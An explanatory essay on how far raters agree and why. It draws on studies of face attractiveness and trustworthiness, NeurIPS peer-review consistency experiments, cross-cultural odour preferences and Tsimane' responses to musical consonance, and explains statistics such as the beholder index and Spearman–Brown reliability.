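The two methods give very different numbers because they measure different things. A squared correlation is the share of the variation in one person's ratings that another person's ratings would predict, so it is the better guide to how well one rater could stand in for another. Noise in either set of ratings lowers it. The beholder index leaves noise out, which makes it the better guide to how far people's stable views coincide.

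Dividing raters' agreement with each other by their agreement with themselves should give roughly the same result as subtracting the beholder index (*bi*₁) from 1, but it gives 91 per cent for gender and 60 per cent for dominance. Part of the gap may arise because some people spread their ratings more widely than others. These differences don't affect a correlation, but the beholder index counts them as private taste.

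With only ten raters per trait, the order of the three middle traits is uncertain. Dominance has the lowest shared part for unfamiliar faces, but trustworthiness has the lowest for familiar ones. The students also gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so they may have remembered some answers or been in a mood that would have passed by the following week. Either would make their private views look more stable than they are. Still, the contrast between the social traits and gender and age is large. The ratings measure only how much people agree about who looks trustworthy, and don't test whether the people who look trustworthy actually are.

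Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, found much the same contrast with about 30 raters per trait. When people heard two words of a greeting, the shared part of their judgements was larger than the private part for gender, age and health. The two parts were about the same size for attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness.

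### When raters answer different questions

Kramer and colleagues asked students to rate how much the person in a photograph looked like their own mother or father, expecting them to disagree. The average correlation between students was only 0.08 for unfamiliar faces, but each student's two rounds of ratings agreed well. This pattern would usually be read as almost purely a difference in taste, even though the students were comparing the faces with different parents.

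Whether a stranger looks like Anna's mother depends on the two faces, and anyone with a photograph of Anna's mother could check Anna's answer. The students disagreed because "your mum" refers to a different woman for each of them. If they had all compared the faces with Anna's mother, they would presumably have agreed much better. Low agreement, even among perfectly consistent raters, therefore does not show that there is no fact to agree on, because each rater may be right about a different fact. The term "private taste" is misleading here because the index measures any stable difference between raters, whatever its cause.

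The same thing can happen less visibly. People rating whether a neighbourhood is convenient may be thinking of different workplaces, and people rating whether a text is clear may have different readers in mind. It helps to look for an unstated "for me" or "for my purposes" in the question and, if there is one, to specify the same person or purpose for every rater.

### The private share depends on the items

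Kramer and colleagues point out that agreement on the gender ratings is inflated because half the photographs showed men and half showed women. Anyone who rated the men as more masculine than the women would largely agree with the others. The students might have agreed much less about which of the men looked most masculine.

Hönekopp measured how strong this effect can be by dividing the faces from each of three experiments into two sets, one with middling average ratings and one with the most and least attractive faces. The average beholder index was 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the extremes. The variance from private taste was similar, at 0.64 in one set and 0.68 in the other, but the variance between faces rose from 0.13 in the middling set to 1.26 in the extreme set. So a statement such as "beauty is half in the eye of the beholder" is true only of a particular range of faces.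 Hönekopp's answer is to use faces that represent the range people meet in ordinary life.

Comparisons between kinds of item are more informative when researchers choose a varied set of each. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate varied sets of 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the beholder index was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. Among the rest, who were told to ignore their own taste and judge what other people would like, it was 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. Most of the disagreement about art therefore remained when women tried to report a common standard, perhaps because they had little idea what that standard was.

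Tastes in voices also differ widely. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, asked 62 people how much they liked recordings of 22 trained singers. The singers sang the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and read the words aloud as if to adults and as if to an infant. Preferences were highly individual in all five styles. Among the three kinds of singing, people agreed least about pop, although the researchers had expected them to agree least about opera.

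### Why an average can be reliable when raters disagree

If private taste is so strong, it may seem odd that research on attractiveness has long reported high agreement. The reason is that many researchers report the reliability of the average rating instead of the agreement between individuals. When *k* people rate each item, averaging leaves the item variance as it was but divides the private and residual variance by *k*. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average is

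*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of an average's reliability, follows it closely when each rater's scores vary by about the same amount. Alpha estimates how strongly one panel's averages would correlate with those of another panel of the same size. Psychologists designed it for tests, which are more reliable when they have more questions. Applying it to ratings means treating each rater as a question.

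Hönekopp gives the example of 80 raters whose judgements correlate at only 0.10 with one another:

*R* = (80 × 0.10) ÷ (1 + 79 × 0.10) = 8 ÷ 8.9 = 0.90.

Any two of these raters agree very little, although most readers would take a reliability of 0.90 as a sign that they agree. At the same level of agreement between raters, the reliability would be 0.25 with three raters and 0.53 with ten.

Real data show gaps nearly as large. Alpha for the abstract paintings was 0.92, although two women's ratings of them correlated at only about 0.2. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a correlation of 0.976 between the average beauty ratings of a set of images in two random halves of the data. Individual participants' ratings correlated with one another at 0.40 on average, and some correlations were negative.

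For the question about parents, ten students produced an alpha of 0.48 for unfamiliar faces. With 80 students and the same correlation of 0.08, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.87. The researchers would then know quite precisely how much each face resembles the parents of students in general, but no student had been asked that.

A high alpha justifies using the average rating if the average is what someone wants to know. A company choosing one face for a poster cares about the average viewer. But a psychologist who finds that symmetrical faces have higher average ratings can't conclude that most people prefer symmetry. Hönekopp recommends that researchers also report how many raters show the preference, especially when claiming that the preference is an evolved trait that nearly everyone has.

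### Stable differences as a kind of noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a similar division in their book *Noise* (2021), which is mainly about professional judgements such as prison sentences. A judge who is harsher than other judges on every defendant adds to what they call level noise. One who is especially hard on thieves adds to pattern noise. One who gives longer sentences after sleeping badly adds to occasion noise, which they treat as the temporary part of pattern noise.

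These correspond to the rater variance, the rater-by-item variance, and the residual combined with shifts between sessions. In Hönekopp's first experiment, the corresponding standard deviations were about 0.52, 0.83 and 0.66 points on the seven-point scale. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is the square root of 0.52² + 0.83² + 0.66², or about 1.2 points.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count even a perfectly consistent difference between two people as noise. That makes sense for a court, where the length of a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, but not for the question of whom someone finds attractive. The variance components are the same in both cases, and no statistic can determine whether the rater-by-item component is error. That depends on whether the raters were supposed to be interchangeable.

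### Two committees for the same paper

Peer review is a hard case because editors want reviewers to be interchangeable in some respects and different in others. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper, first in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times the organisers picked about 10 per cent of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. In 2021 the reviewers didn't know that a second committee existed. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2014 test as a type of "noise audit", a term from *Noise*.

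| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Overall disagreement was only about a third lower than random decisions would have produced. The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, disagreement was 26.6 per cent.

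Agreement was weakest on the top papers. The two committees in 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, but only three were the same. In another 24 cases, one committee unanimously agreed to accept a paper and the other unanimously agreed to reject it. An author who saw only one of those sets of reviews could reasonably have thought the verdict was clear.

Only some of the disagreement was real conflict. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the 203 papers on which the committees had split and received answers about 99. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. Disagreement falls to 16 per cent if decisions that the committees had marked as open to change count as agreement.

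### How much of a reviewer's score is opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who organised the 2014 experiment, estimated how much of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, they fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores. They attributed a variance of 1.28 to the quality of the paper as reviewers in general saw it, 0.24 to the harshness of individual reviewers, and 1.27 to each reviewer's particular view of a paper. Once harshness was removed, half the remaining variance was what they call subjective opinion.

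But each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the 1.27 combines considered opinions with misreadings and passing moods. Stable differences of opinion could account for at most fifty per cent in this model, and nobody knows how much lower the true figure is.

The half that the model attributes to shared judgement is also doubtful. Cortes and Lawrence say that it fits the correlation of 0.55 between the committees, because their model implies 0.50. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers, while 0.55 is the correlation between committee averages. With three reviewers per committee, the Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.50 into 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. In reverse, it turns 0.55 into only about 0.29 between single reviewers on different committees. The 2021 scores from before the discussion, with four reviewers per paper, give about 0.25. Both estimates are in line with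 the studies of grant applications collected by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) in *When zero may not be zero*, where the reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.14 to 0.41 when proposals of every quality were included.

Discussion within each committee may explain part of the gap. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) applied a similar model to nine years of scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and attributed 38 to 58 per cent of the variance to paper quality. Huang warns that this is probably too high, because the public scores date from after reviewers had read one another's comments, and the model treats their convergence as agreement about quality. In the 2021 experiment, discussion within each committee brought the two committees hardly any closer together, with the correlation between them rising only from 0.575 to 0.586.

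A low reliability estimate can also mislead. One study found a reliability of zero among 25 grant proposals, all of which had already won funding, and other researchers cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues show with data from two American agencies that estimates of zero are likely when a study includes only the best proposals, even if reliability is clearly above zero across the full range. The same effect occurred with the middling faces, and it may partly explain why the NeurIPS committees could not agree on the best papers.

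### Did the scores predict anything?

Consistent committees can still choose the wrong papers. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent mistakes may be preferable to consistent ones, because a good but unfashionable paper then has a chance of being accepted somewhere.

As an outside check, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers in the seven years since. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

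The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited. The accepted papers had all scored well, and such a narrow range of scores would predict little even if the reviewers were competent. Citations also depend on fashion and publicity. Still, the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among the accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite.

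Reviewers' comments give some idea of what makes up the "subjective" half. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to divide the 2021 reviews into separate claims. Only 34 per cent of a committee's claims also came up in the other committee, and 81 per cent of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from reviewers noticing different things rather than weighing the same things differently. Some of it was error. The paper under review clearly refuted 18 per cent of the claims that a reader could check against it, although a few of those criticisms may have been fair before the authors revised their text.

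If reviewers disagree because they notice different things, pointing them all to the same issues should help. Liu and colleagues built a checklist from past reviews and had 20 people rank papers with or without it. The error in their rankings, measured against the order from the 2021 conference, was 0.48 without the checklist and 0.22 with it. But a checklist also draws every reviewer's attention away from whatever it leaves out. Averaging cannot remove this shared bias, so the checklist improves a committee's scores only if it reduces their variance by more than the square of the bias it adds.

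## Do raters agree because of the thing itself or because of what they share?

A panel may agree strongly, and agree again when it repeats the ratings, only because its members have something in common. A researcher can test for this by having a different panel rate the same items. If ten French cooks all like the smell of a ripe cheese, the researcher can ask ten people who grew up without eating cheese to smell it too. If the agreement disappears, it came from something the cooks share and the newcomers do not. If it remains, it came from either the cheese or something both panels share.

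Data from a single panel can't settle this. A panel's average rating of an item reflects whatever people everywhere would say about the item, plus the leanings of that particular panel, so

item variance in one panel = variance common to all panels + variance peculiar to this panel.

With several panels, researchers can test whether agreement depends on panel membership by comparing how well raters agree within a panel and across panels. If the correlation is 0.4 in both cases, membership makes no difference. If it is 0.4 within panels and 0 across them, raters agree only with members of their own panel. Asking the same people twice doesn't show whether they agree because of the thing itself or because of what they share, since a preference learned in childhood is as stable as one that comes from the nose.

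Changing the panel can also produce disagreement for uninteresting reasons, such as a poor translation or an unfamiliar rating scale. Careful researchers therefore add control items on which they expect every panel to agree. The test can rule out a shared trait as the explanation for agreement only if the panels differ in that trait, whether the comparison is between two cultures or between experts and paid volunteers.

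### Four cultures and eleven odours

In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) asked 394 people aged 3 to 81 whether they liked 11 odours, most of them from food. The participants were 102 Hadza, a partly hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania; 84 Dani, who farm in the highlands of New Guinea; 95 people from the outskirts of Lahore in Pakistan; and 113 from the Scottish city of Stirling. They sniffed each odour from a pen without being told what it was. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and measured consensus by the spread of ratings within each culture.

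The four cultures put the odours in much the same order. The rank correlation between two cultures' average ratings averaged 0.79, and fish came last in all four. The level of agreement within each culture was similar across the four for jasmine, ginger, cinnamon and thyme, but differed between cultures for the other seven odours.

The ratings of fish show how large the differences could be. The Hadza ratings had a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 47.91, while the Pakistani ratings had a mean of 13.95 and a standard deviation of 22.10. The scale limits how much ratings can vary around a given mean, but this explains only part of the difference in spread. The largest possible standard deviations at those means are 49.98 and 34.65, so the Hadza variance was 92 per cent of its maximum and the Pakistani variance 41 per cent.

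Very few Hadza can have chosen the middle of the scale for the smell of fish, although Kowal and colleagues describe them as rating it closer to the middle. The Hadza had only three possible answers, which were scored as 0, 50 and 100. A group of 100 people in which 47 disliked the smell, 9 were not sure and 44 liked it would produce exactly the reported mean and standard deviation.

The two standard deviations are hard to compare because the Hadza used a three-point scale and everyone else used a five-point one. The researchers gave the Hadza fewer options because most of them were not used to rating scales. A Scot who mildly liked an odour could answer 75, but a Hadza with the same view had to answer 100. If all the Hadza had held mild views and been able to express them, their standard deviation would have been half as large, about 24, and close to the Pakistani figure.

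The share of people who liked fish is a safer comparison. Every Pakistani who liked it gave a rating of at least 75, which is at least 5,625 when squared. The average squared rating across the Pakistani panel was 22.10² + 13.95², or about 683, so at most about 12 per cent of the panel (683 ÷ 5,625) can have liked fish, compared with about 44 per cent of the Hadza. The two panels therefore differed over fish, whatever effect the scale had.

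The reason the Hadza were split is less clear. Kowal and colleagues suggest that those who lived nearer to Lake Eyasi ate more fish, but they had no records of anyone's diet and call the idea speculative. If it is right, the Hadza raters were two groups with different diets. Across all the odours, people tended to like the ones they said they knew, and familiarity explained 13.5 per cent of the variance in liking.

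The researchers had also expected the cultures to agree most about unpleasant smells, because disgust protects people from disease. But the spread was wider for the three disliked odours, fish, garlic and butter (about 33 points), than for jasmine, strawberry and peach (27). This is weak evidence against the disgust theory, since none of the disliked odours is as repulsive as vomit or rotting meat.

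### How much agreement survives

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) directly compared agreement within and between cultures in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*. They asked 225 people from nine non-Western communities, ranging from rainforest hunter-gatherers to residents of Mexico City, to rank ten odours from most to least pleasant. Each odour consisted of one kind of molecule. Ranking avoids the problem of unequal scales, since everybody uses each of the ten places once, but it can't show that one community likes odours in general more than another.

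The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of odours that two people ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.32 for two people from the same community and 0.28 for two people from different ones. Two people therefore agreed on about 66 per cent of the pairs if they came from the same community and only slightly fewer, about 64 per cent, if they came from different ones. Chance would give 50 per cent.

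The variance supports the same conclusion. The odour explained 41 per cent of it, community differences in odour preference explained 6 per cent, and the remaining 54 per cent came from differences between individuals and from noise (the figures are rounded). Within a single community, the odour would therefore have appeared to explain about 47 per cent, and roughly seven eighths of that holds across communities. The ratio of the two taus, 0.28 to 0.32, is also about seven eighths.

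Arshamian and colleagues checked that their method could detect a strong effect of culture. When they scrambled the names of the odours differently for each community, the share due to culture rose to 41 per cent. When they instead reassigned people to communities at random, the share was still 2 per cent, so some of the observed 6 per cent is probably due to chance.

As usual with averages, the communities' average rankings matched far more closely (a correlation of 0.82) than the rankings of two typical individuals. The same data therefore support saying both that cultures agree about odours and that people disagree about them. The Maniq, hunter-gatherers in Thailand, disagreed with one another as much as with outsiders and had no collective preference.

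Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) found a larger role for culture in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, which analysed ratings of 15 odours by 582 people from five societies. The odour explained 14 per cent of the variance and the society 7 per cent. The society figure measures how much each society liked odours in general, which a ranking leaves out, so it can't be compared with Arshamian's 6 per cent. The comparable figure is the extra variance explained when each society may have its own favourites. The full model explained 28 per cent, so subtracting the 14 for odour and the 7 for society leaves about 7 per cent.

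| Study | What differs between panels | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Arshamian and colleagues, 9 communities | Which odours people prefer | 6% |
| Sorokowski and colleagues, 5 societies | Which odours people prefer | about 7% |
| Sorokowski and colleagues, 5 societies | Liking for odours in general | 7% |

The two studies therefore found cultural preferences of similar size. They differ mainly in how much of the variance the odour itself explained, which was 41 per cent in Arshamian's study and 14 per cent in Sorokowski's. Arshamian and colleagues used earlier ratings by New Yorkers to choose molecules that covered the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. A wide range of items raises the shared part of the variance, as it did for attractive and unattractive faces. Sorokowski's odours were mostly everyday ones such as coffee, onion and leather. Cultural preferences were about a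 seventh as large as shared ones in the first study and half as large in the second, and neither ratio holds for odours in general.

The average preferences of the Yali, who farm in the highlands of New Guinea, did not correlate significantly with those of any of the other four societies, and the Yali liked onion much more than the others did. Only 56 Yali took part, so the lack of a significant correlation may be partly due to the small sample. But Sorokowski and colleagues also argue more generally that panels from industrialised countries may overstate how similar people's preferences are, because people in those countries all buy from the same global market.

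That warning applies to the largest of the recent studies, *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* (Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues, 2025), which tested 909 people in 16 regions. All of them lived in cities, and about half were recruited from universities. Each person rated eight odours on 12 qualities, including pleasantness and intensity. Region explained 9.6 per cent of the variance in people's overall profiles, 8 per cent for pleasantness and 17 per cent for intensity.

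To build these profiles, the researchers took the difference between a person's rating of each odour and the average rating, then averaged those differences over all eight odours, so the profiles do not show which odours people preferred. Someone who rated every odour ten points more intense than others did would have an unusual profile but would still put the odours in the usual order. The 17 per cent may mean that people in some regions experience smells more strongly, or only that they make their marks further along the line. A second analysis, based on how different each person found the eight odours from one another, gave region a share of 8.2 per cent.

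### The Tsimane' and musical chords

When the panel of listeners changed, one kind of agreement about musical chords disappeared and another remained. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others unpleasant, or dissonant. The frequencies of two consonant notes usually form a simple ratio, such as 2:1 for an octave or 3:2 for a fifth. Because this ratio is a physical property of the sound and Western panels reliably prefer consonant chords, many scientists assumed that the preference was part of human biology.

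*Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with five panels who had heard different amounts of Western music. The panels were American musicians, American non-musicians, residents of the Bolivian capital, residents of a small Bolivian town, and 64 Tsimane', members of an Amazonian people whose own music by all accounts has no harmony or group singing. Everyone rated the pleasantness of sounds on a four-point scale.

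American musicians preferred consonant chords most strongly, followed by American non-musicians. Bolivian city and town dwellers had a weaker preference, and the Tsimane' had no detectable preference. The Tsimane' did understand the task, since they preferred laughs to gasps, as every other group did. In a second study, the researchers made harmonies from recordings of Tsimane' songs. The Tsimane' consistently liked some of the songs better than others, but they were again indifferent to whether the harmonies were consonant.

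To check whether the Tsimane' could hear the difference between consonance and dissonance, McDermott and colleagues played them tones in which some component frequencies were out of tune, so that Western listeners heard two sounds instead of one. The Tsimane' were worse than American musicians at telling one sound from two, but well above chance. Even the best-performing third of them had no preference for consonance.

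*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians* (McPherson, Dolan et al., 2020) used the same pairs of notes to test what people hear and what they like. The researchers played the pairs to 31 Tsimane' and 28 non-musicians from Boston and asked whether each pair was one sound or two. Two notes whose frequencies are in a simple ratio can blend so well that listeners take them for one, which is called fusion. The intervals alternated between consonant and dissonant as they got wider, so if listeners only found close notes harder to separate, their answers would not follow that alternation. In a separate part of the experiment, the participants rated how pleasant the pairs were.

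| Effect of consonance (Cohen's *d*) | Boston | Tsimane' |
|---|---|---|
| More fusion, synthetic notes | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| More fusion, sung notes | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Greater liking, synthetic notes | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Greater liking, sung notes | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation. Both groups fused consonant pairs more often than dissonant ones, and the octave most of all. The Bostonians also liked consonant pairs better, but the two small Tsimane' figures for liking are not distinguishable from zero.

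Average ratings from Western listeners alone could easily have suggested, wrongly, that people like consonant notes because the notes fuse. When McPherson and colleagues tested 100 Westerners online, an interval's average fusion correlated at 0.85 with its average pleasantness. But listeners whose fusion depended more on consonance were no more likely to prefer consonance. The correlation across individuals was 0.01, although both measures were consistent enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.65. Fusion did not explain preference in another culture either.

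### The dispute over roughness

Several researchers doubt that the Tsimane' results show as much as they seem to. Part of the dispute concerns roughness, a harsh quality that arises when two notes are close together in pitch. If two equally loud tones have frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂, and their average is *f*, then

cos(2π*f*₁*t*) + cos(2π*f*₂*t*) = 2 cos(2π*ft*) cos(π(*f*₁ − *f*₂)*t*).

The right-hand side describes a single tone whose loudness rises and falls *f*₁ − *f*₂ times a second. Tones of 440 and 465 hertz, about a semitone apart, together pulse 25 times a second. Harrison and Pearce (2019), in *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, explain that pulsing 20 to 30 times a second sounds rough. The roughness is much weaker when each ear receives only one of the tones, so it depends largely on how the tones interact inside the ear.

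The Tsimane' disliked roughness as much as Americans did. Armitage, Lahdelma and colleagues (2023), in *Culture influences conscious appraisal*, object that the Tsimane' therefore disliked some dissonant intervals, those of one and two semitones, and that the 2016 study left out the most dissonant chords. But McDermott and colleagues had already separated the effect of roughness from that of the interval. When they played one tone to each ear, which removed most of the roughness, Tsimane' ratings no longer depended on the interval, while American ratings still fell at dissonant ones.

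The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "dissonance". Harrison and Pearce treat consonance as a combination of low roughness, simple frequency ratios and cultural familiarity. On that definition, the Tsimane' share one part of the Western preference and lack another. Armitage and colleagues describe fieldwork in north-west Pakistan that fits this reading. Members of the Khalash and Kho peoples, like Western listeners, disliked a very rough cluster of notes, but only the Western listeners preferred a major chord.

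People can also learn to enjoy roughness. Singers of Lithuanian *sutartinės*, a traditional style for women's voices, sing notes slightly less than two semitones apart and value the bell-like clash. Armitage and colleagues compared 24 of these singers with Lithuanian non-musicians and with Western musicians and non-musicians. Participants heard either a smooth fifth or a rough interval from the Lithuanian style, then classified a word such as "gentle" or "morgue" as positive or negative. People usually respond faster when a sound and a word have the same emotional tone.

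All four groups responded 6 to 15 milliseconds faster when the fifth came before a positive word or the rough interval before a negative one, with no significant difference between the groups. When asked directly, however, the singers rated the rough interval more positively than the others did. The shared reaction makes an automatic dislike of roughness plausible, but doesn't show that it is universal. All four groups presumably grew up hearing Western music, in which fifths are more common than such narrow intervals, so familiarity with fifths could also explain why they reacted alike.

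Popescu, Neuser and colleagues (2019), in *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise*, point out that cultural variation does not rule out a shared biological basis, because culture may build on it or override it. They are right, and fusion seems to be part of such a basis. But if fusion led people to like consonance unless their culture taught them not to, the Tsimane' should have liked it, since they have no tradition of harmony to teach them otherwise.

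### When every human panel agrees

Suppose that every panel on Earth found the same odour unpleasant. The panels would still share the human nose and brain, and some experiences that all people have, such as smelling decay. Arshamian and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a preference is innate or learned by everybody. The agreement could come from the odour, human biology or universal experience, and testing another human panel couldn't separate these causes because its members would share the same biology and experiences.

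Predicting an odour's pleasantness without smelling it can partly answer this question. Arshamian and colleagues used a computer model that predicts pleasantness from a molecule's structure. They trained it on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules, then had it rank the ten in their study. Its ranking matched those of individuals in each community at least as well as a random neighbour's did. That is a modest standard, since one person's ranking is noisy, but it shows that the agreement depends on the chemistry of the odours. It doesn't show that pleasantness is a chemical property, because the model, unlike a thermometer, had to be trained on human ratings.

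Another way to change the panel is to include other species. Arshamian and colleagues cite research in which mice and humans had similar preferences among odours. This suggests that the cause is not specific to the human nose, though mice are also mammals and may have inherited similar receptors. Species probably differ more in hearing. McPherson and colleagues point to evidence that human ears separate frequencies differently from those of other animals. An animal whose ears could fully separate 440 from 465 hertz might hear two smooth tones where people hear one rough tone from the same sound wave.

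Raters may agree about a quality like roughness or pleasantness because of both the item and the rater, rather than one or the other. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs whatever anyone believes, but that fact is about dogs as well as chocolate. Similarly, a judgement can be objective for humans if people make it regardless of their culture, because of how the item affects the human body. Someone can be wrong about such a fact, for example by predicting that people will enjoy a smell that nearly everybody finds disgusting. But a person who enjoys the smell isn't mistaken, because the fact is about people in general.

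Judgements can be objective in this sense to different degrees. The average ranking of Arshamian's ten odours comes close to being objective, although it predicts any one person's ranking poorly. A preference for consonant chords does not qualify, since only people who have heard enough music that uses them seem to have it. Fusion is a better candidate, but the evidence for it comes from only two cultures.

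A judgement about the item alone can be false even if all humans share it. An octave in the fusion experiment consisted of two notes, so the listeners in Boston and the Amazon who heard it as a single sound were wrong, even though they agreed across a very wide cultural gap.

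## Can raters agree and all be wrong?

People agree about which strangers look trustworthy, even when the raters come from different European countries. Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues collected Portuguese ratings of 231 face photographs for *Can I Trust This Person?* (2022). The average ratings closely matched Dutch ratings of some of the same photographs (an intraclass correlation of at least 0.92) and matched Spanish ratings of others fairly well (0.78). But whether someone deserves trust depends on how they behave, and when researchers compare ratings with behaviour, they find little accuracy.

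### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013) asked undergraduates to rate photographs of men for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Some of the men had an honourable public record and others had been in trouble with the law.

| Men compared | Correlation between raters | Cronbach's alpha | Average ratings |
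|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace Prize winners and arrested celebrities (mug shots) | 0.24 | 0.92 | 4.23 and 3.13 |
| The same men, with press photographs of the celebrities | 0.15 | 0.86 | 3.96 and 4.02 |
| Executives without and with a fraud conviction | 0.10 | 0.86 | 3.97 and 3.85 |
| Decorated soldiers and convicted war criminals | 0.19 | 0.92 | 4.12 and 4.01 |

Alpha was high every time, although any two raters agreed only weakly. In press photographs, the celebrities looked as trustworthy as the peace laureates, and raters distinguished the two groups only when the same celebrities appeared in mug shots. The raters had apparently responded to the type of photograph, and a researcher who had used only the mug shots of the celebrities could have mistaken this for insight into character.

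A public record is an imperfect measure of trustworthiness. Rule and colleagues acknowledge that the executives without convictions may not have been caught. The soldiers' decoration, the Purple Heart, goes to people wounded or killed in action, so it is weak evidence of honesty. In a fourth experiment, the researchers therefore observed behaviour directly. They gave 46 students five minutes to answer test questions, with a $100 prize for the best score, and left each student alone with a kitchen timer. An experimenter behind a one-way mirror saw 26 of them keep working after the bell. Fifty students at another university then rated the test-takers' photographs.

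| Trait rated | Correlation between raters | Outcome used as a check | Correlation of average rating with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | Whether the student cheated | 0.06 |
| Intelligence | 0.21 | Score on the test | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | The student's description of themselves | 0.30 |

The raters agreed about equally well on all three traits, so their agreement did not indicate that they would be worse at judging trustworthiness. The evidence for that difference is limited. Fifty raters make an average rating fairly precise, but with only 46 faces, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.2 or −0.2.

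Other researchers have used games played for real money. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022), one player decides whether to hand over 10 Swiss francs. The experimenters triple the money, and the other player decides how much of the 30 francs to give back. Fifty-six people each saw photographs of 31 partners and chose which to trust. They more often trusted partners who looked trustworthy, but partners who gave back more money were no more likely to be trusted. On average, they earned 257 francs over the 31 rounds. They would have earned about 260 by trusting at random and 310 by never trusting anyone. Another 266 people were paid according to how well they predicted the amount each partner would give back, and they could not predict this either.

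The newest experiment had a similar result. According to SKEMA Business School's *Can we tell whether a stranger is trustworthy* (2026), 357 participants in three French cities used neutral portraits to predict how people had behaved in a game, and were right about half the time. *Consensus and (lack of) accuracy in perceptions of avatar trustworthiness*, by Machneva, Evans and Stavrova, found consensus without accuracy when people judged cartoon-like avatars that other players had made for themselves.

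Raters may agree because they all misread the same cue. Rule and colleagues describe a theory that people mistake the shape of a face for an expression. Someone whose mouth turns up slightly at rest looks happy and therefore trustworthy, while someone with low brows looks angry.

### A kernel of truth

Some studies do find that faces reveal a little about trustworthiness. In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) pooled the research and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers will be the more trustworthy one about 54 or 55 per cent of the time. They also found that individual raters did better than chance, especially at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness, but considered the accuracy too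 modest for practical use.

Several earlier experiments with money games also reported about 55 per cent accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues point out that many of these reused the same photographs, and some deliberately used the ones previous raters had judged most accurately. Such experiments can show that new raters agree with old ones about those faces, but not how well people judge faces in general.

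The same problem appears in *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth* (Leivers, Simmons and Rhodes, 2015), which used photographs of 34 women who had reported in confidence how often they had been unfaithful to a partner. Men largely agreed on how faithful the women looked (alpha = 0.81), but their ratings had a correlation of only −0.08 with the women's reports. The researchers then put the women in 17 pairs, each with one who had reported no infidelity and one who had reported at least two instances. When men had to pick the more faithful woman, they were right 57 per cent of the time, and a new group of 60 men was right 59 per cent of the time. Both results were significantly above chance.

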